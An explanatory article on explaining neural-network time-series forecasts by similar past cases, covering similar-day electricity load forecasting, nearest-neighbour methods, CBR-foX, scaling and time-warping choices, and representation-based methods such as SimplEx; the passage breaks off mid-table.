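# Explaining forecasts from opaque models by similar past cases: how it works, what it shows and what it hides

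## What it means to explain a forecast by past cases

Explaining a forecast by past cases means showing earlier periods in the record that resemble the present one, and what followed them. Weather forecasters reasoned this way before they had computers. The method now has a new use because many forecasts come from opaque models, whose steps from input to output are hard for anyone to follow.

Around nine each morning, the organisation that runs New England's power grid forecasts the next day's electricity demand, hour by hour. Suppose a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, predicts that demand will peak at 20,000 megawatts tomorrow, a cold Wednesday in January. An engineer asks why, and gets the demand curves of three cold midweek days from earlier winters with the line "the model expects this because the present resembles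 these earlier periods". How much she has learned about the model depends on what the writer of that line meant.

### Terms

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, and a *window* is a stretch of consecutive values from it. The model takes the latest window as its input, often with other variables such as predicted temperature. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the model forecasts. A *case* is a past window together with what followed it. The *neighbours* of the present window are the cases whose windows are most similar to it by some stated measure.

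*Training data* are the examples the builders used to fit the model, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs came close to the recorded outcomes. The *corpus* is the set of cases from which an explanation may choose. It is often the same as the training data, but it need not be. For example, a time-series foundation model is a large model trained on many series that forecasts new ones without further fitting. An analyst who explains its forecast with cases from the local demand record may be choosing cases it was never trained on.

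The intermediate layers of a neural network turn the window into a list of numbers quite unlike the original values, called its *representation*. Two windows that look different on a chart can have nearly the same representation. The main alternative to explanation by cases is *feature attribution*, which gives each input variable or time step a share of the output. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) gives the example of a credit-scoring model in which income contributes 40% to an approval and the debt ratio 25%. For the January Wednesday, an attribution might credit a certain number of megawatts to the temperature and another to this morning's demand. An attribution uses only the present input to explain the forecast, whereas explanation by cases also uses the past record.

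### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who explains tomorrow's forecast by pointing to past days may be claiming that those days look like tomorrow (resemblance), that the model treats them and tomorrow alike (shared treatment), or that they helped to cause the forecast (causal contribution). Each claim needs its own evidence, and it is easy to make one claim with evidence for another.

Resemblance needs only data and a measure of distance. Nobody has to open the model, or even run it. Tools such as CBR-foX, which looks through the raw history for windows shaped like the present one, begin here, and so does a long-standing practice of grid operators. Chen, Luh and colleagues (2010), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, describe New England's rule for picking a "similar day". The candidate must fall on the same weekday as tomorrow, with Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday counting as one, and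 near the same point in the calendar. Among the days that pass, the winner is the day *i* with the smallest value of

Σ |w_tomorrow(t) − w_i(t)|, summed over the 24 hours t,

where w is wind-chill temperature, or in summer an index of heat and humidity. The rule works well. In the 2006 data, demand on the similar day had a correlation of 0.95 with actual demand on the forecast day (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), against 0.67 for demand two days earlier. That is good evidence about New England's electricity use. It is no evidence about what any particular network does with a cold Wednesday.

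Resemblance also depends on who chose the measure. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, matches the end of 2020 with the 1970s on the growth rate of the oil price, a measure that the forecaster chose rather than one a model learned. That growth rate was comparable to the one during the 1973–74 embargo, but the price itself was moderate, so a match on price levels would have made a much weaker case for the 1970s.

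Evidence that a model treated two cases alike has to come from the model itself. Two Wednesdays may be equally cold, but if one was a public holiday, a network that takes holidays as an input can handle them quite differently. Equal forecasts are also weak evidence, because a hot Sunday and a mild Tuesday might both be forecast at 16,000 megawatts for unrelated reasons. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) addresses this problem for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. Its method multiplies the activity of each unit in the network by the strength of that unit's connection to the predicted class, and compares cases on the resulting contributions. It retrieves neighbours that the network puts in the same class and for which similar features mattered, which is considerably stronger evidence than a shared class alone.

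Saying that a past case contributed causally to a forecast is a claim about what the forecast would have been without it. A case can contribute through training, by changing the model's internal numbers. The direct test is to leave the case out, fit the model again and measure how far the forecast moves, which is the case's removal influence. A case can also contribute as an input. Chen and colleagues feed the similar day's demand into two neural networks, one for slow changes in demand and one for fast changes, so the past day enters the forecast by design. The networks also take in the weekday and the weather, and Chen and colleagues found that errors could be large unless they added today's predicted demand for the last hour before midnight.

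A past case's similarity to the one being forecast doesn't determine how much it influenced the model. A winter day almost identical to tomorrow may have had almost no effect on the fitted model, because hundreds of other cold days would have led to the same fit without it, while a freak day that looks nothing like tomorrow may have had a large effect. Pradeep and colleagues therefore treat retrieving similar cases and estimating a training example's influence as different kinds of explanation that can complement each other. Other measures fall between the two, such as observation weights, which are the numbers that multiply past outcomes when a forecast is written as a sum over them. *LGB+* (2026), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, uses these weights to name the historical episodes behind particular predictions.

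### What followed, and what the model would have forecast

Next to each past day, the engineer could see either the demand that actually followed or the model's forecast from that day's inputs. Explanations do not always make clear which number they show.

Suppose demand on one of the three old days peaked at 19,900 megawatts, which looks like support for the forecast of 20,000. If the model gives 22,000 when run on the old day's inputs, it does not process the two days alike, and the match between the old outcome and the new forecast is, as far as the model goes, a coincidence. If instead the model gives 20,000 for the old day and demand in fact reached 22,500, the model probably does process the two days alike. The case is then a warning that tomorrow's forecast may be too low, because the forecast for the old day was 2,500 megawatts too low. An engineer who sees only one number per case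 cannot tell these situations apart. Even with both, she should be a little careful with days from the training data, because fitting pulls the model's output towards the recorded values and makes its errors on those days look smaller than they would be on new ones.

When the model is wrong, the recorded outcome of a past case can be more useful than the model's own output for that case. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, give an example from image recognition ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). A network that reads handwritten digits mistook a 6 for a 0. The training images nearest to it, by a measure drawn from the network, also looked like 6s, but whoever prepared the data had labelled them 0. Those labels make sense of the mistake, and the network's own outputs for the images would not have revealed that the labels were the source.

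### From weather maps to nearest neighbours

Forecasting from similar cases is much older than explaining with them. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) recounts that until the First World War, weather forecasters relied largely on experience and their memory of past patterns of warm and cold air. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already objected to the underlying idea that the same causes produce the same effects. He argued that this principle is of little use in a world where nothing happens twice, and that physicists need a different one, that *like* causes produce *like* effects.

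Forecasters kept using past cases despite the objection. Time magazine described how a forecaster for the Allied air forces in the Second World War used old weather maps, called analogues, to predict clear skies over Leipzig, 400 miles from the nearest Allied weather station. Reconnaissance crews had reported snow there, but the bombers took off and found the sky clear, and it stayed clear for five more days. One success doesn't show that the method is reliable. On power grids, the similar-day approach was among the earliest ways of assessing demand and is still widely used, according to a review by Borunda, Conde-López and Ruiz-Chavarría of work from 2000 to 2025.

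The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the idea a mathematical form, the method of analogues. Write the recorded states of the system as x_1, x_2, …, x_M, with x_M the present. Search the past for a state x_k that lies within a small distance ε of x_M, leaving out the moments just before the present, which are close to it for trivial reasons. Then forecast the state T steps ahead by reading off what came T steps after the match:

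forecast of x_(M+T) = x_(k+T).

The difficulty is finding a close match. A 1972 thesis, *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, summarises Lorenz's own attempt on five years of atmospheric data. He compared more than 400,000 pairs of states from the same season of different years and found no truly good analogues. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. Cecconi and colleagues show why this should be expected. The chance of finding a match within ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^D, where D is the effective number of independent ways in which the system can vary. They measured D at about 3.1 and 6.6 in two versions of a toy atmosphere, so halving ε leaves about a ninth of the matches in the first and a hundredth in the second. Explaining forecasts by neighbours has the same problem, because a search for the nearest case always returns one, however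 different it is.

Statistics has its own version, *k*-nearest-neighbour prediction, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges first developed in 1951. It averages the outcomes of the *k* closest cases instead of relying on one. In *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R*, Martínez, Frías and colleagues work through a forecast small enough to check by hand. They use monthly temperatures in Nottingham up to December 1930 to forecast one month ahead, with *k* set to 2. They compare the last twelve months with earlier twelve-month windows by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared month-by-month differences. The two nearest windows are at distances of about 6.8 and 8.1. The months that followed them had temperatures of 34.8 and 40.0 degrees Fahrenheit, so the forecast for January 1931 is the average, 37.4.

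For this forecaster, the engineer's question has a complete answer, because the same calculation produces both the forecast and its explanation. The two neighbours are similar to the present by the method's own measure, which is the only measure of similarity it uses. Each supplies half the forecast, and if one were deleted, the third-nearest case would replace it in the average. Anyone can check the explanation by redoing the sum. If the user instead weights each neighbour by one over its squared distance, which the software also allows, the shares become roughly 59% and 41%, the forecast drops to about 37.0, and the explanation changes with it.

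The neighbours still do not show that twelve months was a sensible window, or that Nottingham's weather repeats itself. A neighbour's recorded outcome would also usually differ from the method's forecast for that neighbour's window, because the two-neighbour method would average that outcome with another case's. For longer horizons, one common strategy is to forecast the first month, add that forecast to the window as though it were an observation, and search again for the second. The later neighbours then match a window that is partly the method's own output.

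### Twin systems

Case-based reasoning extends the same idea beyond forecasting. It grew out of work by Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s. Each case holds a problem, the solution someone applied and the outcome. Pradeep and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which the system retrieves similar cases, reuses their solutions with any changes the new problem requires, revises the result after seeing how it works, and retains the new case for later. Because the system draws its solutions from past cases, it can show those cases to the user.

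Neural networks are often more accurate than case-based systems but have no precedents to show. A *twin system* is meant to provide both accuracy and precedents. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) defines it as a network and a case-based system that run side by side on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions. The case-based system, typically a nearest-neighbour search, explains them, using weights taken from the network that reflect how much each feature counts. In the paper's example, a network predicts the price of a house from its size, location and number of rooms. The twin searches past sales, giving most weight to the features that most affect the network's predictions, and presents similar houses that sold for about the predicted price.

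They trace the first true twins to 1999. In South Korea, Shin and Park measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the network's prediction changed, averaged over the training data. That same year, Caruana and colleagues used matching by representation for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They compared the hidden layer's activity for a new patient with its activity for every training patient and returned the closest. In the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham varied the features of a single query, recorded the network's answers and fitted a simple linear model to them, so that the weights suited that query rather than the whole dataset.

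In all of these designs, unlike in the Nottingham forecast, the explanation can differ from how the prediction was made. The network would give the same prediction without the case-based system, and only the weights or activations connect the two. If those describe the network badly, the search still returns comparable houses at believable prices. The explanation is then plausible (people find it convincing) but not faithful (it does not reflect how the model produced its output). Keane and Kenny list fidelity of the weights among the conditions for success, along with an accurate network, neighbours that relate to the query fairly simply, and a user who knows the field well enough to see the relation. They also class twin explanations as *post hoc*, a rationale supplied after the output rather than a view of the process behind it. Their survey screened 1,102 search results and found 34 papers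 describing 21 distinct twin systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether the cases made a model easier to interpret.

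## Finding similar windows in the raw history

The simplest way to find similar past cases for a forecast is to compare only the recorded values, without considering how the model works. An analyst can do this with any model, even one whose supplier keeps its workings secret. How strongly the results support a claim that a past window resembles the current one depends on several choices about what "similar" means.

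### The procedure

Suppose the New England engineer has ten years of hourly demand, or 87,600 values. She wants each case to hold one week of history (168 hours) and the day that followed (24 hours). She lays a frame 192 hours long over the start of the record, saves what falls inside it as the first case, slides the frame forward one hour, saves the next, and carries on to the end. *In-Context Inpainting for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) builds its database of cases in the same way. A history of T values yields

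T − (L + P) + 1

cases, where L is the length of the window and P the length of the continuation. For the engineer that comes to 87,409.

She then scores every case against the present week, comparing only the 168-hour windows because the present has no continuation yet. Adjacent windows share 167 of their 168 hours, so the runners-up to the best match are usually the same week shifted by an hour or two. She removes these near-duplicates and charts the best remaining cases, each with the day that followed.

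The window can move through space as well as time. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths in armed conflicts, moves a three-dimensional box through longitude, latitude and time in steps of half a box. It also tries boxes a quarter larger or smaller, and stores what happened after each match as that match's "past future".

All of this assumes that if two windows closely resemble each other, their continuations should too. *Predicting the Future by Retrieving the Past* (2025) states this explicitly as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the series, so anyone can check it without a forecasting model.

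### CBR-foX

Valdez-Ávila, Pérez-Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *A Case-based Explanation Method for Weather Forecasting*, applied the procedure to daily weather data from a station in Mérida, Mexico, from January 2000 to September 2018. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, to forecast the fifteenth day from 14 days of humidity, vapour pressure and temperature. Alongside the network, they searched for past 14-day windows similar to the latest one. The method became known as CBR-foX.

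For each weather variable, the search scores an old window against the present one with the Combined Correlation Index:

CCI = (ρ − 2d + 3) / 4.

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two windows rise and fall together, whatever their levels. The distance d is the Euclidean distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the windows in the series. Two identical windows have ρ = 1 and d = 0, so the index is (1 − 0 + 3)/4 = 1. Two windows that move in exactly opposite ways and lie as far apart as any in the record have ρ = −1 and d = 1, so the index is (−1 − 2 + 3)/4 = 0. Doubling d lets it vary by two units, as ρ does. The index equals the average of (1 + ρ)/2, which measures similarity in shape, and 1 − d, which measures closeness.

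Valdez-Ávila and colleagues combine the three variables by adding 0.5 to each index, squaring the results and summing the squares. Because of the squaring, a window that matches very well on two variables and badly on the third can score higher than one that matches fairly well on all three. For example, a fortnight with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 4.56, while one with 0.7 on all three scores 4.32, although the indices add up to 2.1 in both cases.

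Finally, they divide every total by the highest one. The best case then scores 1 even if nothing in the record is much like the present, so a reader could easily mistake 1.000 for a perfect match.

The scores form a jagged curve when plotted against each window's position in the record. Valdez-Ávila and colleagues discard scores below 0.7, a cut-off they set by trial. They then replace each score with the average of the scores around it, and repeat this until the curve stops changing. They use the slope of the smoothed curve to find its peaks and valleys, and take the cases from the highest peaks. One drawback is that smoothing favours long stretches of decent matches over a brief excellent one. For example, three neighbouring scores of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.6 average about 0.72, while three scores of 0.8 stay at 0.8.

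*CBR-foX*, by the same group, presents the procedure as a generic tool for any forecasting model, with an option to merge the retrieved cases into one series by taking their average, maximum or minimum. An averaged series is smoother than any of the periods behind it and never happened. The current Python library, CBR-FoX, offers Pearson correlation, Euclidean distance, the CCI and time warping, a measure that tolerates differences in timing. Time warping is the default in the source code, so anyone who runs the library without changing the settings is not using the index from the 2022 papers.

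### What the weather test measured

Valdez-Ávila and colleagues tested the method on one present window. They compared the network's forecast for the next day with the weather that had followed each of the most and least similar past windows. The mean absolute error was about 0.29 to 0.31 for the five most similar cases and 0.37 to 0.43 for the five least similar. The paper on the generic tool gives 0.36 to 0.40 for the least similar five, but the cases it lists are the most similar of the twenty least similar. Over the top twenty and bottom twenty, the errors averaged about 0.30 and 0.39. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, gave z = 5.28. The largest possible value with twenty cases in each group is about 5.4, so the groups hardly overlapped.

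The network's forecast was thus closer to what followed similar fortnights than to what followed very different ones. This is a useful check, because a forecaster would want to know why a forecast differed from what followed every similar fortnight on record. But the test uses nothing from the network except its forecast. Replacing that forecast with the next day's actual weather, or with a decent guess from an almanac, would probably give much the same result.

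Comparing the most similar windows with the least similar is also an easy test to pass. If the window numbers in the published table count days from the first record, the five most similar windows began between mid-June and early September, while the twenty least similar all began between late October and early March. The gap between the two groups may therefore largely reflect the difference between summer and winter in Yucatán, and choosing windows by date alone would reproduce it. A harder test would compare the most similar windows with others drawn at random from the same season. The table also covers only one forecast, and several of its forty windows overlap, so they provide less evidence than forty independent observations would.

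Valdez-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the network gives similar predictions in similar cases. Showing this would require running the network on the old windows, but their test uses recorded weather instead. The description of the generic tool is inconsistent on this point. It defines the stored outcome of a case as the *model's* output for the next time step, but the cases are then evaluated with actual values.

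With the same data and present window, the search would return the same fortnights for a better network, a worse one or one with scrambled weights, so it cannot pass the model randomisation test described later. The quick-start example for CBR-FoX illustrates this. It supplies random numbers in place of a model's forecast, and the code still retrieves five cases and plots them.

### Scaling, and two cases that disagree

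Even as a statement about resemblance alone, "these windows are similar" is incomplete until someone says how they were scaled. Take a present window of three values, (10, 12, 14), and a history with two candidates:

- Case A is (11, 13, 12), followed by 12.
- Case B is (100, 120, 140), followed by 160.

The raw Euclidean distance from the present to A is √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4, and the distance to B is about 189. A is closer by this measure, which suggests the next value will be 12, a fall from 14.

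To match by shape, we subtract each window's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a step called *z-normalisation*. The present window and B both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the distance between them is zero. A becomes (−1.22, 1.22, 0), at a distance of about 1.7, so B is the closer match. B's next value, 160, is 40 above B's mean. Because B's fluctuations are ten times as large as the present window's, the equivalent forecast is 4 above the present mean of 12, or 16.

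The same present window therefore has two defensible nearest neighbours, one supporting a forecast of a fall and the other a rise. A user could find a reassuring precedent whether a model forecast 12 or 16.

The CCI does not settle the matter, because its distance term depends on the rest of the history. Suppose the rescaling divides each distance by the largest one. If B is the most distant window on record, its d is 1 and its index is 0.50, against 0.87 for A. Adding one outlying window about ten times farther away reduces B's d to roughly 0.1 and raises its index to 0.95, while A's stays at 0.87. B then replaces A as the preferred precedent because of a window that no one would consult.

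The analyst must separately choose how to carry B's continuation over to the present. The raw continuation is 160. Adding B's last step, a rise of 20, to the present's last value gives 34. Only full rescaling gives 16. A chart that matches windows by shape but draws the continuation in its original units will mislead anyone who reads a forecast from it.

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise windows by default before comparing them. *PMP* (2023), a paper on privacy in time series, repeats an earlier claim that without normalisation the similarity of time series "has essentially no meaning". *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) recommends z-normalisation where shape matters and subtracting only the mean where the size of movements carries meaning. It chooses between the two by performance on held-out data. The size of movements matters for electricity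 demand because a grid operator has to decide how many power stations to start, and a mild day is a poor precedent for a freezing one even if their demand curves have the same shape.

Some options that look different are the same. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (2020) computes the z-normalised distance between two windows of length ℓ with a formula that amounts to

distance = √(2ℓ(1 − ρ)),

so the distance falls whenever the correlation rises, and both measures rank the cases identically. For A, ρ is 0.5 and ℓ is 3, which gives √3, the 1.7 found above.

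Shape matching works poorly on windows that barely move, because dividing by a standard deviation close to zero inflates noise into a pattern. The same division also inflates the continuation. If a nearly flat case with a standard deviation of 0.05 then jumps by 5, rescaling it to the present window in the example produces a jump of about 163. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?*, had this problem with weather data and switched to a fixed scale for each variable. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) handles it by setting a minimum standard deviation of 0.01.

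### Do similar windows have similar continuations?

Choi and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the whole procedure. For each present window of 96 steps they retrieved the ten nearest cases under several measures. They then computed the mean squared difference between what had followed those cases and what actually came next, counting both from the last value of the window. These are their errors for continuations of 24 steps:

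| Dataset | Correlation | Raw cosine | Distance after subtracting the last value | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.414 | 0.391 | 0.292 | 0.588 |
| Traffic | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.821 | 1.180 |
| Exchange rates | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Solar power | 0.305 | 0.368 | 0.311 | 0.677 |

Raw cosine compares windows without removing their level. The spectral measure compares how strong the cycles in two windows are but ignores when they peak, which probably explains why it did so badly on three of the four datasets. Subtracting each window's last value and then measuring ordinary distance, which keeps the size of movements, did best on three datasets. On longer continuations of 96 to 720 steps, this method beat correlation in all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, by 26% on average.

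Choi and colleagues also trained a neural network to find windows with matching continuations. It beat correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations, but the simple distance in only 7. The comparison slightly favours the simple distance because the error, like that distance, is measured from the last value and keeps the original scale. An analyst who rescaled continuations, as in the case of B, might find that correlation does better.

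Choi and colleagues also tested a control that ignored the present window. It always returned the same old windows, the ones whose continuations were closest on average to those of the other training windows. On their weather dataset, these cases had errors 65% to 72% lower than the cases that correlation picked, perhaps because a continuation with little change is never very far off. On a dataset from electricity transformers, the control did worse than correlation at every horizon tested, so there the present window did help to find useful precedents. A chart of well-matched curves can't show whether resemblance helps predict the future, so this has to be tested for each series.

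### Length and timing

The length of the window also affects which neighbours are found. Very short windows are useless for shape matching. Rising pairs of points, for example, differ only in level and scale, so z-normalisation makes them all identical. Very long windows have few close matches, the same problem Lorenz found in the atmosphere. Valdez-Ávila and colleagues used 14 days for Mérida and left the search for a better length to future work.

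One response is to use several window lengths at once. *SPINEX-TimeSeries* (Naser and Naser, 2024) describes a forecasting algorithm that displays the most similar past segments as an explanation. Its default window is a tenth of the record, with a minimum of ten steps, so for the engineer's ten years of demand it would be a year long. The algorithm can also compare segments about half and twice that length, and it averages the similarities.

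The algorithm also averages over similarity measures, by default cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and time warping. These are less varied than they appear, because Naser and Naser z-normalise each segment first, which makes cosine and Euclidean distance rank segments in the same order. Only time warping can produce a different ranking, and the algorithm skips it when there are more than 500 segments, to save computing time. A longer record can therefore change which past periods the user sees simply because time warping has been dropped.

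*Dynamic time warping* deals with events that occur slightly early or late. Ordinary distance compares the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on, so even a small offset between similar series, as *Rock the KASBA* (2024) illustrates, produces a large distance. Take (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5, 0), the same spike one step apart. Their Euclidean distance is about 7.1. Time warping lets one value pair with several values in the other series, provided the order stays the same, and looks for the pairing with the lowest total cost. It fills in a grid in which

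D(i, j) = cost(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1),

where cost(i, j) is the difference between value *i* of one series and value *j* of the other. The last cell holds the distance. Here the second zero of the first series pairs with two zeros in the other, the spikes line up, and the distance is 0.

Warping suits comparisons of heartbeats or spoken words, where differences in timing shouldn't make two windows less similar. But a grid operator may need to know whether the evening peak arrives at five or at six, and warping hides that difference. Warping two windows onto each other also leaves open where the old continuation should begin. *Think Before You Forecast* avoids this problem with a cruder correction. It shifts the whole case, window and continuation together, by up to eight steps in either direction and keeps the shift with the highest correlation.

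### Several variables at once

Most forecasts use more than one input, and windows with similar temperatures may differ in humidity. The simplest way to compare windows on all the inputs is to compute a distance for each variable and add the distances up, but then the variable with the largest numerical scale dominates the total. *Advancing multivariate time series similarity assessment* (2024) rescales each variable's distances to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates, then multiplies them by weights that the user sets. CBR-foX in effect weights humidity, pressure and temperature equally. The network being explained may not do the same, and for the January forecast an engineer might reasonably give temperature most of the weight.

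*Think Before You Forecast* instead searches separately for each variable, so its nearest "case" can combine the temperature of one week with the demand of another. That may be fine for helping to produce a forecast, which is its purpose. It would be odd as an explanation, because the reader would see a past period that never occurred and could not look up what else was happening at the time.

### Seasons, overlaps and breaks

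Hourly electricity demand rises every morning and falls every night, so almost any two working days correlate strongly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that tomorrow will resemble a particular day. New England's similar-day rule avoids this problem by filtering on weekday and time of year before it compares weather. An analyst can also subtract the usual profile for each hour and weekday and match what remains. This makes cold snaps and holidays stand out, but it also makes noise more prominent.

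Overlapping windows can also match just because they share data. *Time Series Data Mining Algorithms Towards Scalable and Real-Time Behavior Monitoring* (2021) describes the usual fix for these *trivial matches*, an exclusion zone around each window from which the search can take no further match. The search has to apply the zone after each pick, so the third valid neighbour may not be the window with the third-smallest distance, as *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out.

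The width of the zone is a convention. That paper uses half a window, while *NATSA* (2020), a hardware design for the same kind of search, uses a quarter. For Mérida's 14-day windows, the zone would be seven days or about three. The five best cases there include windows 6446 and 6447, which share 13 of their 14 days, so the smoothing had not removed every near-duplicate. Either zone would have dropped one of the two. Window 6456 would have survived both zones, although it shares five days with 6447. These three precedents would then become two, both from the same few weeks of late summer 2017. A reader who counts precedents needs to know how many separate episodes they come from.

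Structural breaks are harder to handle because the windows may show no sign of them. Suppose that many New England homes have replaced oil heating with electric heat pumps since 2015. A cold week in 2012 might match this week's temperatures exactly and still be a bad guide to electricity demand, because homes now use more electricity in the same cold. Restricting the corpus to the years after the break removes the misleading cases, but it leaves fewer to choose from, so the closest match will usually be less similar. Correcting a model's forecasts with old cases can also make them worse. In *ECHO* (2026), corrections from historical cases alone gave the lowest error on seven of nine datasets, but on one of the others the uncorrected forecast was best.

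### Cases whose outcome was not yet known

If an explanation is meant to show what a forecaster could have known, it should include only cases whose whole continuation had happened by the forecast date. *Anomaly Detection on IT Operation Series via Online Matrix Profile* (2021) compares each window of a live data stream only with earlier ones. This excludes future windows, but it isn't enough for explaining forecasts. If the engineer forecasts seven days ahead on 15 January, a window that ended on 10 January is entirely in the past, but its seven-day continuation runs to 17 January. *Think Before You Forecast* gives the correct condition, which is that the start of the case plus the window length and the horizon must not be later than the forecast date.

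The Mérida study cut its cases from the whole series and describes no filter to exclude those later than the forecast. A later fortnight can resemble an earlier one and might be useful to someone studying Mérida's climate. But it cannot show that the forecast was reasonable when the network made it, and it cannot have influenced the network if it came after the training data.

### Showing how a score arises, and choosing a representative set

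A similarity score combines many choices into one number, so a reader may want to see where it came from. Schander, Schultheis and Bergmann (2026) built a display for this in *Explanation of Similarities in Temporal Case-Based Reasoning by Visualization*. It plots the present series and a past case on the same axes and draws a line between each pair of points that the measure matched, coloured by how similar the two points are. With time warping, the lines fan out wherever the measure has stretched one series to fit the other. Clicking on a line shows the values behind it. A histogram shows where the score falls among the scores of all other cases, which would reveal a "best" match that is hardly better than the rest.

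Eleven people with experience of such systems tried the display on 189 short series from a model factory and gave it an average grade of 1.8 on the German school scale, where 1 is the best. They found the histogram less useful than the matching lines. The study measured opinions rather than understanding, none of the series had more than 59 entries, and the display handles one variable at a time. The display is intended for engineers who tune similarity measures, but it would also let the reader of a forecast see at once that A matched on level and B on shape.

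*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) selects past segments to show how a model behaves in general, rather than to explain one forecast. It ranks segments by importance, using formulas for steep trends, values outside a normal range and sudden changes of direction. From the top candidates, it repeatedly adds the segment farthest from those already chosen, as measured by time warping, and allows no overlaps. The resulting set is deliberately varied, whereas a nearest-neighbour search returns cases that all resemble the present and therefore tend to resemble one another.

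In artificial series containing four kinds of event, six segments chosen this way covered all four. Six segments chosen by ProtoDash, an established method for finding representative examples, covered three, and six random segments covered one. On overnight brain recordings, the first method covered 80% of the event types.

Eini Porat and colleagues then showed people six segments with a model's predictions drawn over the real stock prices, and asked them to pick out the same model's predictions from three options. The 49 people who saw segments from INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the 54 who saw segments from ProtoDash and 33% for guessing. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but both did far better than guessing. The standard importance formulas use only the recorded series, so the choice of segments does not depend on the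 model, as with CBR-foX. The participants learned about the model only from seeing its predictions beside the outcomes, which CBR-foX does not show for its past cases.

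## Finding neighbours in the model's internal representation

A search through the raw history returns the same past weeks whichever network made the forecast. To find the weeks that a particular network represents most similarly to the present one, an analyst can compare the network's internal representations instead. She runs every past window through the network and stores each representation as a list of numbers. She then runs the present window through the network and looks for the stored lists closest to its representation.

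In many networks, the last step produces the forecast by multiplying each number in the representation by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. Two windows with nearly the same representation therefore get nearly the same forecast, even if they look very different on a chart. Suppose the New England network has learned that Wednesday's peak depends on the temperature and hardly at all on demand the previous Sunday. Two weeks with very different Sunday demand can then be close neighbours, although that difference would increase the distance between them in a raw search.

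*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates a requirement for such explanations with a heartbeat recording. If shifting the recording in time doesn't change the network's diagnosis, it shouldn't change the examples that explain the diagnosis. Raw Euclidean distance fails this requirement because it is very sensitive to small shifts. Distance between representations meets it only at a layer where the shift doesn't change the representation.

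Raw and learned measures can pick very different cases. Using electricity and traffic data, Choi and colleagues took the 100 best past windows by correlation and the 100 best by a learned representation. The two lists held about 183 different windows on average, so about 17 were on both. Their network learned its representation to find useful precedents, not to forecast, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for a forecasting model.

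### Three neighbours for a rainstorm

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, built a plain nearest-neighbour search for a network that uses an hour of radar images to predict the intensity of rain over Korea one to six hours ahead. The search uses the network's representation at the bottleneck, the most compressed layer, which still holds about 1.65 million numbers. It treats each area of rain on the map separately, so that it compares storms rather than whole maps, and shows the forecaster the three nearest matches.

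For a long east–west band of heavy summer rain, the search returned other long bands. Kim and colleagues had trained separate classifiers to recognise rain mechanisms from the representation, and these linked the returned bands to the same causes as the query, a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific High. Kim and colleagues report that neighbours can share a mechanism even when their shape and intensity differ. When they checked neighbours against labels drawn from forecasters' reports, precision (roughly, the share of neighbours with a matching label) was 0.47 for the nearest three, so more than half of the three cases a forecaster sees may come from a different mechanism. Precision fell to 0.35 for the nearest five and 0.23 for the nearest ten.

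Searching the full layer took 6.8 seconds per query. Kim and colleagues cut this to 1.5 seconds, with almost the same precision for three neighbours, by comparing only the 300 or so numbers that best indicated the mechanisms in the human labels. This makes the neighbours less useful as an explanation, because they now partly reflect how Korean forecasters classify rain. If the network had learned a pattern that nobody had named, the faster search might well miss it.

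In this design, the search for neighbours does not affect the forecast. Some other models use the neighbours to make the forecast, as in *Nearest Neighbor Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025), or compare the present with a few learned patterns, as in *ProtoTS* (2025).

### SimplEx: the present as a mixture of past cases

A list of three neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes to the explanation or whether together they fully explain the forecast. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems with a method called SimplEx.

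The method applies to any network that splits into two parts. The first part, g, turns a window x into its representation h = g(x), and can be as complicated as its builders like. The second part must be linear, so that the forecast is f(x) = Ah, where A holds the coefficients. (An added constant does no harm.) SimplEx then looks for weights w_c on the cases in the corpus, none of them negative and all of them adding up to one, that bring the mixture

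ĥ = Σ w_c h_c

as close as possible to h. Because the second part is linear, the same weights also apply to the forecasts:

Aĥ = Σ w_c A h_c = Σ w_c f(x_c).

Mixing the raw windows would not work, because the model's forecast for an average of three weeks generally differs from the average of its forecasts for each week.

Take a network whose representation has only two numbers and which computes peak demand in megawatts as 17,600 + 500 × the first + 1,000 × the second. Tomorrow's representation is (2.4, 1.2), so the forecast is 20,000. The corpus holds three past days:

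| Past day | Representation | Network's forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | 17,600 | 0.1 |
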